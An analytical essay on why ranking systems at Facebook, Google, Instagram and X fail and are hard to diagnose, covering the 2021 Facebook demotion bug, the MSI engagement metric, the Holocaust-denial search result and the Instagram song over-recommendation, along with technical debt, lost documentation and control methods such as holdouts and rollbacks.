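Facebook lowers the ranking of some posts instead of deleting them, such as those from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly flagged. In October 2021, its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report, says that the system was spreading posts it should have demoted, and that views of posts from such accounts rose by up to 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

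The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and returned several times, until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022, about five months after they first noticed it. According to internal documents, the cause was a technical problem that had entered the system in 2019 with no noticeable effect at the time.

Meta blames a software bug, so the cause was apparently not something a neural network had learned that nobody could read. A bug can still be hard to find if it comes and goes, because engineers get few chances to compare the system with and without it. This bug was also old, which would have misled anyone who started with the most recent changes. Meta hasn't explained what the bug was or why it began to matter in October 2021.

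Meta disputes how serious the fault was. The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks. Meta's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the inconsistencies occurred five times, coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics, and had no meaningful long-term impact on those metrics.

Both accounts could be accurate. If repeat offenders normally get 1% of views, a 30% increase raises their share to only 1.3%. That looks small on a company-wide chart, but it means 30 million extra views in every 10 billion. The figure of one half also seems to be the share of the feed that was at risk, not the share that was harmful.

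*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) draws a broader conclusion than one bug can support, since small companies have bugs too. But five months is a long time for a problem Facebook had put in its second-highest category of urgency.

### Rewarding "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-documented ranking failure was a deliberate change. In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. According to Metz, who reported on internal documents for CNN Business, the company quickly planned a new metric that December and launched it early in 2018. It called the metric meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give the points for each type of interaction:

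| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. An angry comment could earn as many points as a kind one. If half of the comments counted as significant, they earned 240,000 points before any multipliers, the same as 240,000 likes.

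Facebook's staff had seen signs of trouble by then. In surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. An internal report from April 2019 quotes a Polish party's social media team, which estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties' accounts are examples of the mechanism Clementson proposes, in which ranking changes what people post.

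The data scientists also found that a component called "downstream MSI" contributed to the problem. It raised a post's position if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020.

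Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her notes of the meeting, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". More than a year later, in August 2021, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The delay was due less to ignorance of the cause than to the expected drop in MSI, the metric that had caused the problem.

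By that metric, the original launch had worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy. But a data scientist wrote in a 2020 memo that Facebook had never established why engagement fell. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

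Facebook denies that the change divided society, and its spokesperson pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook had a team to limit this.

Some of the evidence against the change is weak. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) reports that the tracking company NewsWhip found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics. However, NewsWhip compared one year's articles with another's, which can't separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of the news. The tests of downstream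 MSI are better evidence because Facebook changed that component and measured what followed.

### A denial site at the top of Google

In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page on the white supremacist site Stormfront that listed ten supposed reasons why it didn't. The Guardian reported this on December 11. Google initially declined to remove the page, according to Quartz's *Google has no intention of removing a Holocaust-denier from the top*. On December 20, the company told Fortune (2016) that it had improved its algorithm to favour credible content and preferred systemic changes to demoting individual sites.

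The first fix was unreliable. Search Engine Land's *Official* reports that a page from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum took first place on some devices while Stormfront kept it on others. Sullivan reports in *Google’s top results for ‘Did the Holocaust happen’ now expunged* that Stormfront had disappeared from the first page by December 24 but was back three days later, below the museum.

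Outside experts disagreed about whether Google had changed anything. Barry Schwartz, who founded the website Search Engine Roundtable, saw no evidence of a new algorithm and suspected a publicity exercise. Danny Sullivan, who had followed search for 20 years, thought the change was real but weak. Meanwhile, news articles about the scandal began to rank for the query, and a search specialist built a site to compete with the denial pages. Either could have moved Stormfront down even if Google had changed nothing.

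The query's rarity helps explain why Google didn't catch the problem. People made this search about 300 times a day, out of 5.5 billion daily searches, or about one in 18 million. If Google drew 15,000 test queries at random from all searches, the chance of including this one would be about one in 1,200. Even if it were included, one terrible result would hardly change the average.

The cause is still uncertain. One theory was that the people who typed this query were often sympathetic to Holocaust denial and clicked on the denial page, which raised its position. At the time, Google denied that clicks directly affected rankings in this way. Later testimony about Navboost, Google's table of past clicks, makes the theory more plausible. At 300 searches a day, an 18-month record would cover more than 160,000 searches, enough to produce the thousands of clicks needed for Navboost to have a strong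 effect. But Google hasn't published the clicks for this query, and links to the page could also explain its position.

In April 2017, Google announced that it had adjusted its signals to make such results less likely and had given its raters more detailed examples of low-quality pages. It did not identify the signals. In the Department of Justice notes, Nayak used the case to show that engineers must decide how varied the results should be. Varied results may help someone who searches for "Michael Jordan", a name several people share, but variety is a poor goal for a question of historical fact. Google could change its signals to reflect this judgement without establishing exactly why Stormfront had ranked first.

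### Instagram and X in 2025 and 2026

On February 26, 2025, Instagram's Reels feed began to fill with videos of people being hurt or killed, even for some users who had set the sensitive content control to its strictest level. Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed an error, but CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* notes that the company gave no details. Some of the videos had received millions of views, and Instagram declined to reveal the full scale of the problem, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025).

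A later CBS News investigation found that violent videos were still easy to reach on Instagram. Gambling sites and other advertisers that Meta had banned were paying the accounts that posted them to include promotions. Meta may well have fixed the February error, but these payments gave people a reason to keep supplying videos that Instagram could wrongly recommend again if another safeguard failed.

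A harmless error in 2026 shows how little users can infer from what they see. Instagram suggests songs to accompany people's stories, and it kept suggesting "Higher", a 1999 hit by the rock band Creed. On August 11, one user speculated that the band was paying Meta. Stereogum's *Instagram Admits Its Algorithm Has Been Recommending Too Much Creed* (2026) reports that Instagram confirmed on October 8 that it was recommending the song to more people than intended. Public complaints had begun at least 58 days earlier, but Instagram hasn't revealed when its engineers first noticed the error.

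Users had the same suspicion about a 2008 song by Soulja Boy, but Instagram replied that this was "not a bug" and that the song was simply popular. *Social Media Platform Apologizes to 1990s Rock Band* (Catlin, 2026) reports that the company was still investigating the Creed suggestions. Users can't tell a popular song from one that Instagram over-recommends by mistake. Even Instagram's usage figures may not fully distinguish the two, because its suggestions also affect usage.

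X found a different kind of mistake in July 2026. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that data on which users follow each other was "missing from the algo". People therefore saw fewer of their friends' replies, and the reply section felt more like a "battleground". In response, X began to boost posts from mutual followers. Hutchinson says the change shouldn't have been necessary, because following someone is an obvious signal of interest. The data may have disappeared when X removed hand-engineered features from its ranker, but Bier didn't give a cause or a date.

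### Entangled models and unknown users

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a widely cited paper from Google, uses the idea of technical debt to explain why such systems are hard to maintain. Engineers take on technical debt when they choose a quick solution that will make later work slower or riskier. Machine learning adds to it because models blur the boundaries that programmers normally use to keep one part of a system from affecting another.

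Sculley and colleagues sum up one form of this problem, entanglement, as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a ranker calculates a page's score as 0.6 × clicks + 0.4 × links, and popular pages tend to have plenty of both. The links team removes spam, which makes link counts more informative. The next retraining changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7. The clicks team has changed nothing, but its signal now counts half as much, and any explanation that relied on the old weight is wrong.

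Entanglement also makes repairs risky. If a signal has been faulty for years, the model has learned weights that compensate for the fault, so correcting the signal can make rankings worse until the model is retrained.

The paper also describes undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Suppose a model predicts the chance that someone will reply to a post. Another team finds the predictions in a shared log and sends a notification whenever one exceeds 5%. The model's owners then retrain it, which halves every prediction. A list sorted by these predictions stays in the same order, so the owners see no problem. But notifications stop for every post that used to score between 5% and 10%, and the notification team may spend weeks searching its own code for the cause.

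Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure how often such failures occur. Their account fits the delayed and intermittent effects of Facebook's demotion fault, but Meta has published too little to show that entanglement was the cause. Google's practice of combining separate, readable signals limits the problem. Agents that redesign rankers automatically could make it worse by making more changes.

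### Tracing data inside Facebook

To explain a model's output, engineers need to know which data went into it. In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division described serious gaps in this knowledge in an internal document, which Franceschi-Bicchierai published in 2022 in the Motherboard article *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data, Or Where It Goes*. The engineers compared the data to ink poured into a lake, which nobody can put back in the bottle. They wrote that they lacked adequate control over how Facebook's systems used data, and so couldn't confidently promise that the company would not use particular data for a particular purpose.

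In March 2022, two Facebook engineers gave similar evidence in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. According to Biddle's report for The Intercept that September, a court-appointed expert asked where the company kept all its data about a user. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could answer and said it would take several teams to trace the data on the advertising side alone.

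Facebook denied that the 2021 document showed a failure to comply with privacy law, because the document didn't describe all the company's controls. The company also said it was unsurprising that no single engineer could locate every piece of data. That is fair, since several teams can together understand a system that no individual does. But assembling those teams after a failure is slow, and someone has to know which ones to ask. Both accounts concern data and advertising more than the News Feed, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking.

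### Lost knowledge and missing records

An engineer at Google can also understand one signal in depth and know little about another that affects the same result. Kim founded the company's page quality team about 17 years before the 2025 call and spent many years developing Navboost, but knew few details of eDeepRank, the system for making language model signals more readable. The U.S. Department of Justice notes also mention that a separate team developed the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts that helps search interpret some queries.

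Staff turnover makes this division of knowledge worse if people don't write things down. Zarashaw testified that Facebook's engineers produced few documents as they worked, and that the code often served as its own design document. Code can record what a system does, but usually not which alternatives its author rejected or why, and that knowledge may be lost when the author leaves. In April 2023, Musk told the BBC that Twitter had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500 since he bought it. A company with fewer long-serving engineers has fewer people who would remember that the old ranker used data on mutual followers, though it would be speculative to blame these departures for the absence of that data three years later.

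Companies can also lose the tools they use to understand a ranker. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists an internal post by a Facebook employee who missed a discontinued tool called "Understand This Post's Ranking". The tool had helped staff see why a post ranked where it did.

Launch decisions based on metrics give teams little reason to spend time on explanations. An engineer can launch a change that raises MSI without knowing why it works, but may have nothing to launch after spending a month finding out why an earlier change worked. Zuckerberg's condition for extending the downstream MSI fix had the same effect at the top of the company, because staff could explain the harm convincingly and still have the extension rejected over its effect on MSI.

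Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep poor records. In August 2024, Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained employees not to write terms such as "market share", and it deleted internal chats after a day by default. That default would also have deleted chats about why a ranking signal had gone wrong, unless someone chose to keep them. However, the ruling was about evidence of anticompetitive behaviour, so it doesn't establish that engineers failed to document ranking changes.

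### Control without explanation

Companies can have considerable control over a ranker without being able to explain it. In April 2017, Schwartz (2017) reported that Google had counted 1,653 search launches, 9,800 live experiments and 130,336 search quality tests. If each launch needed only one live experiment, about five out of six experiments did not lead to a launch. Testing therefore stopped many changes that engineers had thought worth trying, whether or not anyone understood why they failed.

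Long-running control groups, also called holdouts, can catch effects that short tests miss. Suppose a company launches 20 changes in a year, and each raises visits by 0.1% in its own two-week test. Together, they should raise visits by about 2%. To check this, the company can withhold all 20 changes from a small random group of users and compare that group with everyone else at the end of the year. A difference of only 1.2% would mean that some gains faded, overlapped or were only noise in the original tests. The company would know that its launch tests overstate progress, even if it couldn't say which of the 20 changes fell short.

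Facebook surveyed people in a holdout from its 2018 ranking changes, according to Cameron and colleagues. Another internal document from that year reports that people immediately used the News Feed less when Facebook turned ranking off. Its author concluded that ranking was probably good, but argued that it had also made friendship on Facebook less meaningful, because a good ranker lets people add hundreds of weak acquaintances without seeing many of their posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. An ordinary holdout could not settle the disagreement, because people in the control group still have friends whose habits formed under ranking.

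Engineers can also reverse a change before they fully understand it. When Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts, it cut the spread of false content without having to explain the score of any particular post. To reverse a change, a company needs a record of what it changed and when. Meta's agents for search suggestions, for example, store each accepted change as a separate entry. Some organisations also publish their tests, such as Wikimedia, whose projects include Wikipedia. It published a report on two experiments with learned ranking in August 2017. One was an ordinary A/B test, and the other mixed results from two rankers in a single list.

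These methods work best when harm follows soon after a change and appears in something the company measures. Facebook could not have ended the October 2021 demotion surge by undoing that week's launches if the fault dated from 2019. Control groups would not have helped either if the same bug affected everyone. Reversing a launch also doesn't remove the data collected while it was live. If a faulty ranker promotes violent videos for a month, the restored ranker may train on people's reactions to them unless engineers remove those reactions from the logs.

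### Failures that stay private

The public cases can't show how often rankers fail. Suppose a company has 1,000 ranking faults in a year and fixes 990 of them within a day. If journalists learn about five of the other ten, every publicly known fault will have lasted a long time, and someone who read only the news would greatly underestimate the company's engineers.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because many failures may never become public. After the demotion fault, Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, asked, "How would we even know?" The public learned of that fault through a leaked report. Much of what is known about the 2018 change also comes from leaks, mainly thousands of pages that a former employee gave to Congress. *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) describes a company with abundant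 data on harm but halting solutions. Those documents are strong evidence of what some employees knew, but a critic of the company took them, and they may not represent all its work. Meta may also look worse than its competitors partly because more of its documents have leaked.

Personalisation makes some failures especially hard to see. People noticed the Creed problem because Instagram kept suggesting the same song to all of them and they could compare what they saw. If it had suggested a different unsuitable song to each person, everyone might have assumed that the app had misjudged their taste. Anyone could check Google's answer about the Holocaust, but if a feed slowly showed one teenager more videos about dieting, strangers would have nothing to compare.

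Companies could make this sample less selective by listing all their serious ranking incidents, with the dates when staff noticed, diagnosed and fixed each one. Facebook already grades incidents internally by urgency, so it should have much of this information. Without such lists from several companies, outsiders can't tell whether five months was unusually long or typical for finding a fault.
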